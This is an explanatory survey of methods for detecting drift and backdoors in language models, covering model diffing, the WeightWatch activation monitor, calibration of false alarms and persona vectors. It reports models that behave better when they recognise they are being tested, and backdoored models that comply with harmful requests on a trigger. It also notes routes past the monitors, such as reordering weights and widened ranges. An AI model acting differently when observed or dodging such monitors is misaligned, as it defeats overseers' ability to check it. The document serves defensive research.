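Outsiders usually have to compare closed models by their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares agents by summarising each action in their logs and looking for kinds of action that are more common in one group of models than in another. People then judge which of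 these are misbehaviour and which are only different strategies.

A developer can also compare internals. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how the company tracked evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could behave worse in real use. Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model rather than comparing two releases, which made the task easier because one sparse autoencoder worked for both snapshots.

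Anthropic measured which features' average activation rose most between the snapshots. On artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the largest rise was in a feature for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own written remarks about being in a test could not have caused the rise. But the ten features that rose most also included ones for word fragments, document formatting and JavaScript code, so researchers still had to pick out the features that mattered, as they did in the studies of emergent misalignment.

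They also applied Goodfire's logit amplification to the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model described the scenarios as tests more often, and often did so earlier in its answer.

To find out whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the features it had found, along with other directions related to fiction and testing. Without suppression, the final model's output identified the scenario as a test in more than 80 of 100 cases, and the model misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the directions reduced mentions of testing, and suppressing some raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so general disruption probably does not explain the increase.

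Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. The effect also varied widely by scenario type. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained some of the model's improvement on these tests, but that its behaviour had also improved in other ways. A behavioural test alone could have shown that the model often mentioned being tested, but not how it would behave when that recognition was suppressed.

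Anthropic recommended making such internal audits a standard part of safety testing before release, and it used model diffing again for Claude Opus 4.5. The results were harder to interpret. On three tests of misconduct, one of the features that rose most was for narrative storytelling. Anthropic calls the significance of these trends unclear in the model's system card, and suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as stories. The company also tracked a hand-picked set of features on some reinforcement learning transcripts and saw no substantial rise in the features for evaluation awareness or deception.

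The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days before its release. The conclusions it shared are about the model's behaviour, such as whether it sabotaged research and how often it mentioned being tested. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Tests and real use also seemed largely distinguishable in its internal representations.

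These system cards document a developer's use of diffing before release. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists research studies of fine-tuning, distillation, architecture and pretraining, but no routine checks by companies that host models. The experiments on live monitoring described below used recorded conversations and benchmark prompts rather than live traffic.

### Watching requests with WeightWatch

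Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, checks each request as the model processes it. It decomposes the weight difference between a fine-tune and its base model, and takes the 20 output directions with the highest gain from each of the two matrices in a layer that write to the residual stream, or 40 per layer. It does not need to translate these directions into words, because it only learns what range of values is normal for each one:

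1. Run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each of that layer's directions.
2. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.
3. Flag a new request if the similarity at any token falls more than 0.01 outside the range for any direction.

Suppose one direction's similarities range from −0.08 to 0.12 on ordinary conversations. A token that scores 0.125 would pass, but one that scores 0.19 would raise an alarm.

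This adds little computation. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which gives 1,280 directions of 4,096 numbers each. Computing the similarities takes about 5 million multiplications per token, compared with nearly 7 billion for running the model itself.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on backdoored fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, which normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains a trigger. They calibrated it on public chat datasets that contained no deliberate attempts to use the backdoors. The table shows the share of triggered requests that WeightWatch flagged before the model began answering and by the end of its answer, along with the false positive rate on ordinary chats.

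| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | One secret word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Low-rank | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Low-rank | Any of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Low-rank | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Low-rank | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
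| All weights | One secret word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One secret string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's summary says that WeightWatch caught 93% to 100% of triggered completions with a false positive rate below 1%. This is true of eight of the nine set-ups. In the exception, two of the three trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the monitor may have learned to treat them as normal during calibration. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with three rare words, WeightWatch still caught only 69.70% of completions. That model was also somewhat incoherent, which may have made its backdoor harder to detect.

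Incoherence also seems to have affected detection in an earlier version of the experiments that trained all the weights. Low-quality training data made those models incoherent, and WeightWatch flagged an average of 56% to 99% of their completions, depending on the type of trigger. The rates in the table come from new models trained on better data. A carelessly made backdoor might therefore be harder to catch than a well-made one.

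On the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, WeightWatch did much better than two alternatives. The first flagged requests on which the fine-tune's activations differed most from the base model's, and caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered requests at a 2% false positive rate. It also flagged many harmful requests without the trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those too. The second, BEAT, adds each incoming text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. BEAT needs no access to the model's internals, but it caught at most 32% of triggered requests at the same false positive rate.

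In a test early in training, WeightWatch flagged every prompt containing the trigger at step 100 in all three models with a single secret word, although the backdoors trained into all the weights matured only at around step 250. It was probably responding to a word that the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise, whether or not the word had any effect yet. Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly found that trigger words ranked highly even in control models without a backdoor. A host would still want to know about a request containing a secret word, but a harmless product name from the training data could raise the same alarm if it was missing from the calibration chats.

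WeightWatch can also detect requests about subjects that developers have trained a model to forget. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three such models, calibrating on about 30,000 conversations that excluded the forgotten subjects. WeightWatch flagged 91.00% of completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95.42% of those about harmful subjects in another. In the third, trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, it flagged only 36.21%. It wrongly flagged between 0.74% and 1.79% of ordinary chats.

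### Calibration and false alarms

The number of ordinary conversations needed for calibration follows from a short argument. Suppose that a host has seen $n-1$ conversations and that the next one comes from the same mix of traffic. Each of the $n$ conversations is equally likely to have the highest similarity to a given direction, so the chance that the new one sets a record is $1/n$. The chance that it sets a new low is also $1/n$. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most

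$$\frac{1}{n}\times 2 \times t = \frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, $t = 1{,}280$. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1%, the host needs $2 \times 1{,}280 / 0.01 = 256{,}000$ conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan used 45,000 conversations to set the ranges and another 5,000 to measure false positives. With 45,000 conversations, the formula guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 5.7%, but they measured 0.2% to 0.7%. The guarantee is loose partly because it adds up the risks for all the directions, while a strange conversation probably exceeds many ranges at once and still counts as one false alarm. The margin of 0.01 also prevents some alarms. The host can therefore use far fewer conversations than the guarantee requires, but has to measure the false positive rate instead.

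Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when real attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, and ten contain a real trigger. A monitor that catches all ten will also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person spent 30 seconds on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours. At the measured rates of 0.2% to 0.7%, the monitor would still raise 2,000 to 7,000 false alarms.

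The false positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of conversations. Starting from a rate of 0.5% at 45,000 conversations, a host would need about 22 million conversations to reach 0.001%, assuming the trend continued and the traffic stayed the same.

To avoid having people read every alarm, the host could have the base model or the previous release answer the flagged requests. This might give 1% of users a worse answer, but it would keep the suspect model from acting on the trigger. The host could also run a slower, more accurate check on only the flagged requests. If that check wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have about 100 false alarms to review. The real number would probably be higher, because a conversation strange enough to cause a false alarm in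 one check may also cause one in the other.

After WeightWatch flags a request, it widens the range to include the new value. This prevents repeated alarms about a harmless new subject, but it also means a trigger could go undetected the second time it appears. A host should therefore widen a range only after someone has confirmed that the request was harmless.

### What WeightWatch found in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

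The same directions can help an auditor discover what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their pretrained models, then ran each chat model on the same million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten of the conversations with the highest similarity and ten of those with the lowest, and summarised each group in at most ten words. The table shows the number and share of each model's summaries that contained certain words.

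| Word in the summary | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math or formula | 23 (2.1%) | 64 (5.3%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Refusal | 61 (5.4%) | 67 (5.5%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Step | 11 (1.0%) | 18 (1.5%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Emoji | 26 (2.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Politics or political | 6 (0.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, an image generator | 5 (0.4%) | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (0.3%) |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that nobody had documented Qwen's tendency to use emojis before. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in at least 70% of their answers and OLMo in 30%, which suggests that Qwen and Llama more often worked in steps.

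The counts are a poor measure of how strong a behaviour is. OLMo and Llama had almost the same number of emoji directions, but OLMo used emojis about four times as often. The evidence about politics is weaker still. Three examples chosen at random from Qwen's six political summaries mention politics only in passing, and one of them mainly describes programming and algorithms.

OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can also check the directions against it. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples examined but produced no political directions, while Midjourney content made up only about 0.1% and produced three. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data on a subject doesn't always change behaviour, and they recommend confirming findings from the directions with behavioural tests.

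A monitor works best if the conversations used to calibrate it contain no triggers, so that a trigger stands out. But an auditor can discover a backdoor this way only if some of the conversations they use contain the trigger, because otherwise nothing in them will show what the direction represents.

### Persona vectors as measures of drift

Persona vectors track particular traits, whereas WeightWatch flags anything unusual. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can find it by subtracting one set of average activations from another, as they do for refusal. The three Llama personas that Jiralerspong and Bricken translated for Qwen came from a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025.

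To measure drift, a developer can run the old and new models on the same prompts and compute

$$d = \big(\mathbb{E}_x[h^{\text{new}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h^{\text{old}}(x)]\big)\cdot v,$$

where $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A positive value for the sycophancy vector means that the new model's activations lie further in the sycophantic direction. This could provide an early warning, since activations may shift before answers change noticeably.

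A host can also track the average of $h(x) \cdot v$ on live requests, but that number can change even if the model does not. Suppose the average is 2 on medical questions and 1 on everything else. If medical questions rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall average rises from 1.1 to 1.3, although the model responds to each kind of question as before. To distinguish changes in traffic from changes in the model, the host could regularly run a fixed set of prompts and compare the results with those from live traffic.

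Research on emergent misalignment gives mixed evidence that this kind of monitoring works. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o gave an early warning of misalignment, but training all the weights of a Qwen model on insecure code did not shift its activations towards the misaligned persona. Finding almost no shift therefore does not rule out a change in behaviour.

Tracking many traits can also take a lot of compute. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit open-weight models, and a full test of layers and steering strengths took about 13 GPU-hours per trait. A screen that needs less compute scores a model's ordinary answers to 20 to 40 prompts, then predicts whether the model already shows the trait, could be steered to show it, or refuses to give examples of it. These predictions agreed with the full test on 92.5% of traits in an 8-billion-parameter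 model and 88.5% in a 20-billion-parameter one. However, the screen uses only the model's answers, so it would not provide the early warning that activations might.

### Missing references, changing traffic and larger models

Without the base model, there is no weight difference to decompose. Zhong and Raghunathan instead decomposed the fine-tuned model's own weights, testing this on the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning at a false positive rate of about 10%. They caught every triggered completion in two of the models, fewer than half in two others, and only 7% in the last, which is no better than flagging at random.

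A low-rank adapter avoids this problem because it stores the weight difference in a separate file. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the 5% of the adapter's attachment points that behave most steadily on clean instructions. It rejects a prompt before the model answers if the adapter's activations spike unusually strongly on a few tokens.

A malicious supplier can also make a reference model useless by reordering the units inside a fine-tune and adjusting its weights to match. The fine-tune's answers stay the same, but each weight now lines up with the wrong weight in the base model, so the directions WeightWatch finds are meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method is not robust to this, but point out that the weight difference would be suspiciously large, which a host could check for.

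A monitor that learns what is normal from past requests can become less reliable when traffic changes. The formula for false alarms assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones, which fails when a service adds a language or attracts a different group of users. On a separate set of 1,000 chat prompts, WeightWatch's false positive rate in one poisoned model was 1.30%, compared with 0.78% on the chats set aside during calibration. BEAT had a similar problem. Its false positives were measured on 100 short prompts, but ordinary traffic includes requests to summarise a passage, and adding such a request to a harmful one can also stop a model from refusing.

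More false alarms would at least show the host that something had changed. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can also stop following its concept on a new kind of text, letting dangerous requests pass without an alarm. They advise developers to keep measuring performance on live data and to combine internal monitors with behavioural safeguards. A host could measure performance by regularly sending test requests with a known trigger through a copy of the system.

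It is unclear how well these monitors would work on larger models. WeightWatch's experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model with 80 layers would have 3,200 directions, so the host would need 640,000 conversations to guarantee a false positive rate of 1%. A large model has probably also gone through more varied post-training, so the 20 strongest directions in each matrix might miss a small backdoor.

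The compute needed rises more steeply for methods that train a feature dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders, one kind of feature dictionary, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a model with 9 billion parameters. Anthropic's system cards show that a developer can still compare snapshots of a commercial model with a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer. An outside auditor could do the same only if the developer provided access to both snapshots.
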